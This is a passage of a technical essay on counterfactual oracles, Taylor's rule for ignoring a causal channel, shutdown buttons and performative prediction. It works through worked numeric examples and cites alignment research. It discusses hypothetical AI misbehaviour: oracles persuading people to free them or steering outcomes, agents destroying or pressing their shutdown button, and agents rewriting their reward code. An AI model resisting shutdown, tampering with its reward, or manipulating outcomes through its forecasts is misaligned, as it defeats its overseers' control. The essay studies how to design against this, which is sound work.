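where the variance, Var(F), measures how widely F is spread around its average. If the answer cannot affect F, only the second term depends on o, and it is zero when o = E[F]. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a whole family of such rules. Take any smooth curve that bends upward, draw the tangent at o, and let the score be the height of that tangent at F. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the expected score is highest when it touches at the average of F.

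The oracle's expected reward is P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]. The oracle cannot change P(E), the probability that its forecast is erased. When the forecast o is erased, nobody reads it, so the distribution of F does not depend on o. The best forecast is therefore E[F | E], the average outcome given that nobody reads the forecast.

If the oracle were instead rewarded for answers that people had read, both terms of the squared error would depend on o. It could then improve its score by making the outcome more predictable, for example by driving a company into bankruptcy so that its share price is easy to forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that strictly proper scoring rules make honesty the only best response when forecasts do not affect outcomes. When they do, the forecast with the best score is typically one that the forecaster would want to revise after accounting for its effect.

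Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the design to withstand an oracle of unlimited intelligence, so they assumed that at least one possible answer would persuade people to set it free. The oracle gains nothing by giving that answer, because its reward is fixed at zero if people read it, and a poor forecast only lowers its score if the random device erases it. The argument assumes that the oracle cannot deceive the automatic scorer or influence the device, and that it values only its reward for the current question.

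### The 26 companies

To show what happens when readers do react, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers respond, and a company with an unread profit of u earns

0.7u + 0.6o

The network learned only from episodes where its forecast was erased, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the ones where people read the forecast. If a company would earn 6 with no forecast published, the oracle forecasts 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast o that stayed true after publication must satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5.

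Armstrong and O'Rourke show the remaining error only as a curve, but a short calculation gives the level where it should settle. The trained network forecasts u and the company earns 1.3u, so the error is 0.3u. The average of u² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the mean squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. An oracle that forecast 1.75u for each company would have no error. If true value is accuracy in the episodes that people read, the loss is about 19.1. It would be a hundred times larger if all profits were ten times larger.

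An investor who uses the forecasts only to pick the most profitable company loses nothing. If the oracle publishes a forecast for every company, each profit rises by the same 30%, so the ranking stays the same. The company with the highest forecast, 25, is still the most profitable and earns 32.5. The error matters when the investor compares a forecast with something the oracle did not forecast. If a bond pays 30, the investor will choose it over a company with a forecast of 25 and earn 2.5 less.

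The result also changes if the oracle names only one company. Suppose readers raise the named company's profit by 30% and leave the other companies' profits unchanged. Any company with an unread profit of at least 20 then becomes the most profitable if named, since 1.3 × 20 = 26. An oracle rewarded for being right when people read its answer would have six correct answers to choose from, while the counterfactual oracle has one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking an ordinary oracle questions where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by announcing it. They consider an ordinary oracle suitable for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not it answers.

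### Warnings and reassurances

For some questions, people need to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman observes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want to use its predictions to keep them from coming true.

Suppose a town has a 0.9 probability of flooding if nobody issues a forecast, and a published forecast of p prompts residents to build defenses that reduce the probability to 0.9 − 0.8p. The only accurate forecast is then 0.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 0.9, which reduces the probability to 0.18. This forecast is inaccurate, but it leaves the residents much safer than the accurate one would. After a few years they may doubt the warnings, since floods would follow fewer than one in five. The evidence that the warnings are sound comes from the erased episodes, in which nobody built defenses and the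 town flooded nine times out of ten.

A forecast made as if nobody will read it misleads people who take it as a description of what they will find. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route that turns out wrong because so many drivers follow it. A counterfactual oracle would make the same mistake. If the recommended road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers who follow the forecast, and the alternative always takes 30 minutes, the recommended road is slower once more than 1,000 drivers take it.

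A reassuring forecast can do much more damage. Suppose a town's dam has a hidden crack. An inspection costs 1 and would find the crack in time for a free repair, while a collapse would cost K. The town inspects the dam unless the oracle predicts that it will hold. If nobody reads the answer, the inspection goes ahead and the dam holds, so the correct answer given erasure is "it will hold". If the town reads this answer, it cancels the inspection and loses K when the dam collapses. Without the oracle, it would have spent only 1 on the inspection. The oracle therefore causes a loss of K − 1, which has no limit because K can be as large as we like.

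An oracle could not give a definite answer here that stays true after people read it. A forecast that the dam will hold leads to a collapse, and a forecast that it will collapse leads to an inspection that saves it. The town needs to know whether the dam will hold if nobody inspects it. If the forecast affects the dam only by changing whether the town inspects it, the answer to that question is the same whether or not anyone reads it, and the town loses nothing extra by acting on it.

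Training an oracle to answer this question is a problem, though. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise the automatic system has no result to score. For the dam, the town would have to skip the inspection in every erased episode. With an erasure probability of 1% and K = 1,000, the town would lose an average of 10 per question, ten times as much as if it inspected the dam every time. The method is better suited to choices where a wrong decision does little harm, such as which of two advertisements to run.

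### What erasure costs

Even when a forecast that assumes no readers is the right one, people don't get to see it in the episodes where it is erased. In the flood example, an erasure raises the probability of a flood from 0.18 to 0.9, so erasing 1% of forecasts adds 0.0072 to the average risk. More frequent erasures would give the oracle more to learn from but leave the town without a warning more often.

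Learning from erased answers alone is also slow. At a rate of 1%, it takes 100,000 episodes on average to produce 1,000 erased ones, and a question about next year's profits takes a year to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke save some time by letting the oracle answer many questions in one episode and adding up the scores. One erasure can then provide hundreds of scored forecasts, but the oracle learns less from them than from the same number of forecasts in separate episodes, because they all cover the same stretch of history.

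When an oracle's answer is erased, people who urgently need one will be tempted to ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle may anticipate it. The first oracle's best answer is then the average of F given that people did not read its forecast but probably read the second oracle's.

Suppose that the company with an unread profit of 6 very rarely has a forecast erased, and that its staff always consult a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased. The second oracle forecasts 6, people read it and the company earns 7.8, so the first oracle's best answer becomes 7.8. When people read that, the company earns 8.88. With a third oracle in reserve, the first would forecast 8.88. Each further backup undoes more of the erasure's effect, moving the first oracle's answer closer to 10.5, the forecast that stays true once people read it. An oracle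 repeatedly retrained on its own effects would also reach 10.5.

### Erasing the answer only in the model

Holtman's oracle avoids most of these drawbacks because the erasure happens only in its planning model, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would best predict what happens in that model and shows it to real people every time.

But the oracle now has to predict a situation that never occurs in its data. Holtman interprets real erasures as exploration, where a learner tries something unusual to see what happens. He suggests that his oracle could learn instead from occasions when people saw an answer to a different question, since they learned no more about the present question than they would have from a blank screen. This seems reasonable for an unusual question but less so for a daily share price, because readers can infer a good deal about today's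 forecast from yesterday's.

One of the 26 companies earns a profit of 6 if people see no forecast. Suppose an oracle has published many different forecasts for this company and learned that it earns exactly 4.2 + 0.6o when people see a forecast of o. The oracle still cannot work out the profit without a forecast, because the formula covers only published forecasts. Even a forecast of 0 would reduce the profit to 4.2, while a blank screen leaves it at 6. Without real erasures, the oracle needs another source for that figure, and no later observation will correct an error in it. Holtman's version also has the second-oracle problem, because people in the model may consult another oracle when they see a blank screen.

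### Predictors without goals

Users of a general predictive model could try to get the same effect by asking for a prediction on the condition that nobody will see it. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on fixed data to ignore the effect of its own predictions even without this condition, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is less confident. The training data contains no cases where the model's own predictions could have affected the outcome, so training doesn't teach the model either to account for such effects or to ignore them. What it does after deployment depends on how it generalizes.

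Conditioning a model on its prediction being ignored creates a new difficulty, because people rarely ignore a powerful predictor. The model may infer that something strange has happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, and predict what would follow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends that people commit in advance to ignore the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, much as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design. Chance would then explain why a prediction was ignored, though the model might still infer that another AI had tampered with the generator.

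Other predictors are a more serious obstacle. Even if people ignore this model's output, another AI may predict what that output would have been, and people may read that prediction instead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* is generally pessimistic about the approach for this reason and finds it somewhat more promising to ask for predictions about a world without any powerful AI. Such predictions would describe the real world less accurately as AI spreads.

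Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a proposed predictor that estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data and has no goals of its own. The version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lets users ask how likely an event is if the answer is deleted immediately. But if the system's data rule out that deletion, the answer is undefined. A conditional probability is the probability that the event and the condition both occur, divided by the probability of the condition. An impossible condition makes this zero divided by zero, so any number would fit, and a hidden goal could influence which one the system gives. Actually deleting some answers would also help here, because the condition would then be rare rather than impossible.

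*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes that a second copy of the system check whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm. The second copy accounts for people's reaction to the answer, which the first copy ignores. In the dam example, it could predict the canceled inspection and recommend withholding the answer. The check doesn't change the forecast, so the drivers in the traffic example would still get the wrong travel time unless the check classed a traffic jam as harm.

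Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so a forecast made as if nobody will read it rests on a false assumption. If the outcome depends on what the readers come to believe, the forecast describes a different world from the one they are in. The objection is convincing for the road and the companies but weaker for the flood, where residents ask what would happen without a warning because they want to know whether to change it.

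### Forecasts that stay true once read

Work on Scientist AI has since moved away from answers given as if unread. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a predictor that ignores its own effect risks systematic error, while one that takes the effect into account may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. The paper proposes asking the predictor "what would the probability be if you answered q?" for different values of q, but acknowledges that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

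Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build a design around these questions. The predictor treats the release of a forecast as an intervention in the world, and separate code decides what to release. The released value q should satisfy

q = predicted probability of the event, given do(release q)

The released forecast is therefore a fixed point. To keep the predictor from steering events, its designers train it on a fixed set of data and never reward or select it for what happens after it gives an answer. It can then predict the effects of its forecasts without having learned to prefer any of those effects. The counterfactual oracle's reward does depend on later events, but the erasure prevents its answer from influencing them.

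Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, and the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, but experiments would have to support that assumption. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and worry that it may arrive too late to matter.

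There may also be several forecasts that would stay true once released, or none. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the answer. A forecast of 0.1 discourages everyone and comes true, while 0.9 encourages them and also comes true. A forecast of 0.8 comes true as well, though only precariously. Whoever picks one of these numbers is deciding the company's future. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the separate code, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit and may select the safer forecast. If no forecast stays true, the code can release one that comes close. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast.

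Heitzig would avoid the choice by having the oracle report a set of values. The set must consist of the outcome if people ignore the answer and every outcome that follows if they act on some part of it. He proves that a smallest such set always exists, so the oracle has nothing to choose. In simple cases where higher forecasts lead to higher outcomes, the oracle can report the set as a range from the outcome if people ignore the answer to the fixed point reached by asking repeatedly.

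We can apply this rule to the earlier examples if we assume that the oracle always reports an unbroken range and that readers who see the range act on some value within it.

| Kind of answer | Company with an unread profit of 6 | Town at risk of flooding |
|---|---|---|
| As if unread | Says 6, company earns 7.8 | Says 0.9, risk falls to 0.18 |
| True once read | Says 10.5, company earns 10.5 | Says 0.5, risk is 0.5 |
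| Heitzig's range | Says 6 to 10.5 | Says 0.18 to 0.9 |

The range is never wrong about the company, but an investor could not use it to choose between the company and a bond that pays 8. The range can also leave out possibilities that matter. If the founder's chance would be 0.1 without any forecast, the smallest set contains only 0.1, and she never learns that a forecast of 0.9 could also have come true. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every self-fulfilling value.

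In the flood example, the design by Bengio and colleagues would release 0.5 if it followed the fixed-point rule, and the risk would then be almost three times as high as after the counterfactual oracle's warning. The residents would do better to ask what will happen if the system releases no forecast. The design can already answer this, because its safety check compares the harm expected from releasing an answer with the harm expected from withholding it. Heitzig's range includes the 0.9 they need but doesn't identify it as the risk they face if they do nothing.

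## Ignoring one channel: the paperclip maker and its shutdown button

An oracle's designers can hide its answer, but people will notice what an acting agent does and may press its shutdown button. Under Jessica Taylor's rule, people can still react, but the agent's calculation leaves out one channel (a route by which its actions affect its utility).

### The rule

Let d be the distribution from which the agent draws its action, and let d′ be any alternative. To score d′ against d, draw an action A from d and use it only to determine the ignored variable B. Then draw a separate action A′ from d′ and let it determine everything else, with B kept at the value it already has. In *Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel*, the score is

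v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

and C is the outcome. The fixed points are the distributions d that no alternative outscores. Because A and A′ are separate draws, B is as likely to take each value as it is in reality, but it has no connection with the action under evaluation.

Taylor gives the example of an agent that maximizes a reward signal and ignores its influence on the code that computes the reward. Suppose a day of work on the task earns 1, while a day spent rewriting the code earns nothing for the task but adds 100 to the reward. If the agent takes the original code as given, working scores 1 and rewriting scores 0. If it takes the rewritten code as given, working scores 101 and rewriting scores 100. Working is better either way, so it is the only fixed point. The agent loses 99 by the stated measure, but the designers never wanted to give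 it that reward.

The same reasoning can be foolish elsewhere. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a tax-dodger who argues that he should not pay because he will wish he had kept his money whether or not he goes to jail. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Like the agent with the reward code, he takes the channel as given and chooses what is best in every case. The agent's designers wanted it to ignore its effect on the code, but the tax-dodger has good reason to consider his effect on the risk of jail.

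Thorstad directs this criticism at agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral about how long they run. The agents collect coins on a small grid, where they can also press a button that postpones their shutdown. They learned to choose between short and long games at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as the chosen length allowed. If a short game brings 1 coin and a long one N, an agent that picks each half the time averages (N + 1)/2 coins. That is (N − 1)/2 fewer than it would get by always postponing shutdown, and the loss grows without limit as N grows. Thorstad considers this a large loss to accept for safety, because an agent can often do more good if it runs for longer. But the agent can get the extra coins only by postponing shutdown, and the designers wanted it to have no reason to do that.

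### Why the agent may have to randomize

Taylor's simplest shutdown game has four actions. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, unless someone presses the button, which switches the agent to a utility that rewards shutting down.

| Action | Effect on the button | Utility without a press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No press | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Press | 0 | 5 |
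| Make 10 paperclips | A human presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No press | 9 | 0 |

No single action is a fixed point. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and given no press, making 10 paperclips would be better. If it makes 10 paperclips, a human presses the button, and given that press, shutting down at once would be better. Given a press, shutting down is also better than the agent pressing the button itself, and given no press, making 10 paperclips is better than destroying the button.

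When the agent takes the chance of a button press as given, its best action is to make 10 paperclips if that chance is below 0.5 and to shut down if it is above. Making paperclips makes a press certain, and shutting down prevents one. At 0.5 both actions score 5, so the agent can choose each half the time, which makes the actual chance of a press 0.5, as it assumed.

Taylor's proof that a solution always exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It pairs each distribution d with the set of distributions that score highest against it. Any mix of two top scorers is also a top scorer, and the pairing has a closed graph, a form of continuity. The theorem then guarantees that some d belongs to its own set. Finding such a d is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

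Nash equilibria often involve randomizing too. The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Imperfect Information* explains that an agent would randomize only between actions with the same expected utility. In a penalty kick, the kicker sticks to particular odds so that the goalkeeper cannot exploit a habit. The paperclip maker has no opponent, and its odds have to be even because any others would change the chance of a press, which would make one of the two actions score higher.

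The agent expects a utility of 5 from this mix but always gets 0, because it shuts down when its utility counts paperclips and makes paperclips when its utility counts shutting down. Destroying the button would have given it a utility of 9, so it loses all the utility it could have gained.

### The ten-step game

Taylor's longer game has ten steps. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. A human presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. The agent can see whether anyone has pressed the button. If nobody presses it, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If someone does, its utility is the number of steps it spends shut down, including the step on which it shuts down.

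Taylor first suggested that the agent make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, and then shut down, but this mix is not a fixed point. It makes the chance of a press 0.5 and has a modified value of 5. With that chance held fixed, the agent can get a modified value of 6 by making eight paperclips and looking at the button. If it sees a press, it shuts down for the last two steps and gets 2. Otherwise it makes two more paperclips and gets 10.

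Let p be the chance of a press after step eight. Shutting down at once scores 10p. Working while watching the button scores

2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p

The two are equal at p = 5/9, and every other plan scores lower there. Below 5/9 the agent would always work, which would make a press certain, and above 5/9 it would never work, which would make a press impossible. The only solution is therefore to set out to make ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and to shut down at once with probability 4/9. Its modified value is 50/9, or about 5.56.

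In reality the agent never gets to ten paperclips, because whenever it works, the human presses the button after the eighth and the agent shuts down, which earns 2. It earns 0 if it shuts down at once, in which case nobody presses the button. Its true value is 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, or about 1.11.

| Plan | Modified value at p = 5/9 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Work until a press, then shut down | 5.56 | 2 |
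| Shut down at once | 5.56 | 0 |
| Destroy the button first, then make paperclips | 5.11 | 9 |
| Press the button first, then shut down | 5 | 9 |
| Make seven paperclips and stop | 4.78 | 7 |

The rule gives its highest scores to the two plans that earn the least. No plan can earn more than 9, because making ten paperclips always leads to a button press, and the agent cannot spend all ten steps shut down in a game where someone also presses the button. The loss is therefore 9 − 10/9, or about 7.89.

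Designers would accept part of this loss. They wanted an agent that neither destroys nor presses the button, and the solution does neither. The best plan that leaves the button alone is to make seven paperclips and stop, so designers give up 2 by ruling out tampering. The other 5.89 is harder to justify. An agent that stops at seven is respecting a limit if the human presses at eight because eight paperclips are too many, but if the human only starts checking at eight, the agent is dodging the check, and its designers may be less pleased.

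The loss depends on how late the human steps in. If the human pressed the button after k paperclips, the agent would set out to work with probability 10/(10 + k), and its true value would be 10(10 − k)/(10 + k). The best attainable value would still be 9.

| Human presses after | Chance that the agent works | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 paperclip | 0.91 | 8.18 | 0.82 |
| 4 paperclips | 0.71 | 4.29 | 4.71 |
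| 8 paperclips | 0.56 | 1.11 | 7.89 |

An early press does little harm because the agent sees it and can spend most of the game shut down. The loss also grows with the length of the game. With 100 steps and a press after 80 paperclips, the true value is about 11 and the best attainable value is 99. If the number of paperclips before the press rises in proportion to the number of steps, the loss grows without limit.

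The agent might do better if it couldn't see the button. It would then be indifferent between all numbers of paperclips at p = 0.5, so any mix that kept the chance of a press at 0.5 would be a fixed point, including Taylor's original one. The true values of these mixes range from 4.5 for a mix of seven and eight paperclips to 0 for a mix of none and ten. But they all have a modified value of 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer those with higher true values. When the agent can see the button, the modified value rises to 5.56, but the only solution has a true value of 1.11.

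### Wrong expectations and discarded evidence

In the copying game, where an opponent repeats the agent's digit, the agent wrongly expects 0.5 but loses nothing. If it could also walk away with a guaranteed 0.4, it never would, because whatever distribution it takes as given for the opponent's digit, one of its own two digits has an expected score of at least 0.5. It would still get 0 but would now lose 0.4, because its mistake no longer applies equally to every option.

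An agent can also lose value while predicting its own earnings correctly. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses the button if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth 10 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 8 if it isn't, and either is worth nothing otherwise. The agent should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which earns 9 on average.

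Under Taylor's rule, the agent scores its options against a separate run of the game with its own coin. That coin is independent of the one the agent has just seen, so the agent takes the chance of a press to be 0.5 even after heads. A paperclip then scores 5 and a staple 4, so the agent always makes paperclips. It earns 5 on average, as it expects, which is 4 less than it could have earned.

Suppose a paperclip is worth α and a staple is worth β, with α > β. The agent then loses β/2 out of an attainable (α + β)/2, and the fraction lost approaches one half as the two values approach each other. If they are equal, the rule allows every policy, including making a paperclip only on tails, which earns nothing.

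The agent in this game cannot affect the button, so an ordinary agent would have no incentive to tamper with it. A path-specific agent would lose nothing, because its baseline starts from the situation in which it is choosing. If the coin landed heads, it would predict that the button will be pressed and make a paperclip.

The designers had reason to remove only the agent's own influence, though one could defend Taylor's rule by saying that the coin matters only through the button, and that they asked the agent to ignore that channel. If people start walking toward the button, or lightning damages the agent, a press becomes more likely, and a useful agent would begin to shut down safely before causing more harm. Taylor's rule makes the agent disregard such signs until the button is pressed.

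The paperclip maker and the coin-flip agent therefore lose value for different reasons. The paperclip maker ignores the correlation between its action and the button. It assumes a 5/9 chance of a press whatever it does, although the button is always pressed if it works and never pressed if it shuts down at once. The coin-flip agent's action never affected the button, so it loses value by ignoring information about what the button will do.

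### Armstrong's fixed baseline

Stuart Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* gives a simpler method. It calculates the distribution of the ignored variable from the evidence so far and a second distribution over actions, which the agent does not optimize. In the coin-flip game, the evidence includes the result of the flip, so the agent makes the right choice every time and loses no value.

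In the ten-step game, the agent no longer needs to randomize. If the designers supply a press probability below 5/9, it works until the press and earns 2. If they supply a higher one, it shuts down at once and earns 0. Taylor's solution earns 10/9. *Human Control* credits its causal indifference method to Taylor, but the method is closer to Armstrong's because it gives the two possible instructions fixed, equal weights. With those weights, working scores 6 and shutting down scores 5, so the agent works and earns 2.

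Armstrong acknowledged that his version might behave oddly because there may be no natural choice for the second distribution. For example, a commenter wrote that if the distribution describes random actions, people may have no reason to press the button, so the agent sees no point in checking it. In the ten-step game, an agent that moved at random would make eight paperclips in a row only about once in 65,000 games. If checking has any downside, an agent with this baseline will probably not look at the button late in the game, so it makes ten paperclips, misses the press and earns 0. Taylor's baseline avoids this problem because it matches how often people actually press the button.

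Another suggestion was to update the baseline after every step, so that the agent counts what it has already done and treats only its next move as random. After seven paperclips, a random move leads to a press half the time, either because the agent presses the button or because it makes the eighth paperclip, so the agent has reason to watch the button. But if it expects no later press, it scores making the eighth paperclip at 6 and stopping at 5, so it carries on and actually earns 2.

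Updating on evidence can also make the agent want to change its own future choices. Suppose that before the coin lands, the agent treats the button as equally likely to be pressed or not, independent of the coin. Always making paperclips then scores 5 and following the coin scores 4.5, so the agent would want to change itself to ignore the coin when it saw it. Its designers could prevent this by keeping the link between the coin and the button in its model and cutting only the link from its actions to the button. If the agent instead conditions on the button's state, it keeps the link to the coin but gains a reason to make bad bets. Cutting only the right link is harder when the evidence is a person walking toward the button, because the agent's earlier paperclips may be why the person is walking there.

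A commenter also suggested taking the baseline from an accurate predictor of the agent, perhaps an oracle. Since the baseline affects what the agent does, the prediction must still be accurate after the agent uses it. In the ten-step game, the only such prediction is a 5/9 chance of a press, which gives Taylor's solution again, with its true value of 10/9.

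## Stop-gradients: predictors retrained on data they have changed

Under Taylor's rule, an agent takes a variable as given, at whatever value its own behavior produces. Engineers impose nearly the same rule, usually without intending to, when they retrain a predictor on data that its earlier predictions have changed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges that applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank trains its next model on the resulting defaults, it treats them as facts about the applicants, even though the old model helped cause them. Here the ignored variable is the data, and the true value is the model's accuracy when it is used.

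### What a stop-gradient does

Most predictors learn by gradient descent. A training program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the error changes as each of the model's parameters changes, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A stop-gradient makes the program treat some quantity as a constant in this calculation, even though the quantity depends on the parameters. Programmers write it as "stop_gradient" in the TensorFlow library and "detach" in PyTorch. Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that it leaves the quantity's value unchanged and sets only its gradient to zero.

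When predictions affect outcomes, the gradient has two parts. The direct part is how the error changes when the predictions change but the outcomes stay the same. The feedback part is how the error changes because the outcomes respond to the predictions. A stop-gradient on the outcomes removes the feedback part. Ordinary training omits it even without a stop-gradient, because the program reads the outcomes from a file of past cases, which doesn't include what would have happened under a different model.

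Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[error(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model, θ_O, has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model, θ_S, has the lowest error on the data that it produces, with those data held fixed:

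θ_O minimizes E[error(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

θ_S minimizes E[error(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data in the definition of θ_O, but only the predictions in the definition of θ_S. In game-theoretic terms, θ_O is the best choice for a leader who moves first and knows how others will respond.

Retraining is a way to search for a stable model. Each round fits a new model to the data that the previous model produced, then deploys it. If the models stop changing, the final one is the best fit to the data it produces, so it is stable. Engineers can also take one small gradient step after each round of data collection. Each step follows only the direct part of the gradient, so this procedure also settles at a stable model. Treutlein and Hudson show that it is the same as gradient descent with a stop-gradient on the outcomes.

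### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature x is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the actual probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ measures how informative the feature is, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin's bias. Let both be 0.2.

Before the model is used, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when x is +1, so training gives θ = 0.2. Using the model raises that probability to 74%, so retraining gives θ = 0.24. The next round gives 0.248, and the sequence converges to 0.25.

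| Model | θ | Prediction when x = +1 | Actual probability | Risk (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest squared error even though its forecasts are wrong. Overstating the odds makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the forecast were accurate, this would reduce the error from 0.1875 to 0.1789, and the overstatement adds only 0.0044.

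To find the loss for any μ and ε, expand the squared error:

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This parabola has its lowest point at θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε). Each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, which stops changing at θ_S = μ/(1 − ε). The height of a parabola above its lowest point grows with the square of the distance from it, so

loss = (1 − 2ε)(θ_O − θ_S)² = μ²ε² / ((1 − 2ε)(1 − ε)²)

With μ = ε = 0.2, the loss is 0.0042. It falls to 0.0006 at ε = 0.1 and to 0.000004 at ε = 0.01. When ε is small, the distance between the two models is roughly proportional to ε. The loss follows a parabola, so it grows with the square of that distance and therefore roughly with the square of ε. The loss in this example also stays small when influence is stronger. Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be less than ½ − μ so that every probability stays between 0 and 1, and within that range the loss never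 exceeds about 0.023.

### A bound for smooth problems

For a broad class of problems, Perdomo and colleagues prove that

|θ_O − θ_S| ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another if probability were a pile of earth. L is the fastest rate at which the error can change as a data point moves, and γ is how sharply the error curves upward as the parameters move away from the best fit to fixed data.

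The reasoning behind this inequality also gives a limit on the loss. Let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the stable model has an error at least γd²/2 lower than the optimal model's, because it is the best fit there. The optimal model's own data differ from these by at most εd, so using its own data can lower its error by at most Lεd. Therefore

loss ≤ Lεd − γd²/2 ≤ L²ε²/(2γ)

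The loss can't be negative, so d is at most 2Lε/γ, which is the published result. The right-hand side is the largest value the middle expression can take for any d. Ignoring weak influence therefore causes only a second-order loss throughout this class, as long as L and γ stay the same. In the coin example, forecasts between 0 and 1 give L = 1 and γ = 2, so the distance is at most 0.2 and the loss at most 0.01. The actual values are 0.083 and 0.0042.

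### A stable point that is the worst choice

These limits mean little if L is large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem whose only stable point is the worst model available. The data consist of a single number z = εθ, and the error is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ²

With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, we can read this as a bus company's planning problem. Let θ be the number of buses and z the number of regular riders, in suitable units. The service brings a benefit of θz and costs θ²/2 to run, so the error is the cost minus the benefit. Ridership follows the service, with z = 0.75θ, so the net benefit is 0.75θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.25θ². This grows with θ, so the company should run as many buses as it can.

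A planner who takes ridership as given does best by setting the number of buses, θ, equal to the number of riders, z. With 8 buses there are 6 riders, so the planner cuts the service to 6 buses. If ridership stayed at 6, this would raise the net benefit from 16 to 18. But some riders leave because of the cut, and the net benefit falls to 9.

| Round | Buses | Riders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
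| 1 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The service shrinks toward zero, which is the only stable point and the worst choice. If the company could run up to 10 buses, the loss is 25, and if it could run up to 100, the loss is 2,500. The loss can be arbitrarily large because there is no limit on how many buses the company could run. The bound in the previous section also grows, since L equals the largest possible θ here.

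Retraining still converges because each cut is only three-quarters as large as the one before, and convergence depends on the size of successive changes, not on whether they help. In general, retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so it converges to zero whenever that ratio is below 1. Zero is the worst choice when the ratio is above ½, so retraining converges to the worst model when the ratio is between ½ and 1.

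The loss is large in that range, where influence is moderate, but zero when influence is weaker or stronger. If riders equal only 0.4 times the number of buses, the service isn't worth running, and retraining correctly shuts it down. If they equal 1.25 times the number of buses, the planner keeps seeing more riders than buses and correctly expands the service to its maximum.

Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, looked for conditions under which gradient methods can find the optimal model. The theorems relax some earlier requirements but assume that the optimal model is also stable, which rules out cases like the bus service.

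### Retraining that never settles

Some problems have no stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes US school districts that predict which students will graduate and give extra help to those with poor prospects. Suppose students of a certain kind have a 0.4 chance of graduating without help and 0.8 with it, and schools help anyone whose predicted chance is below 0.6.

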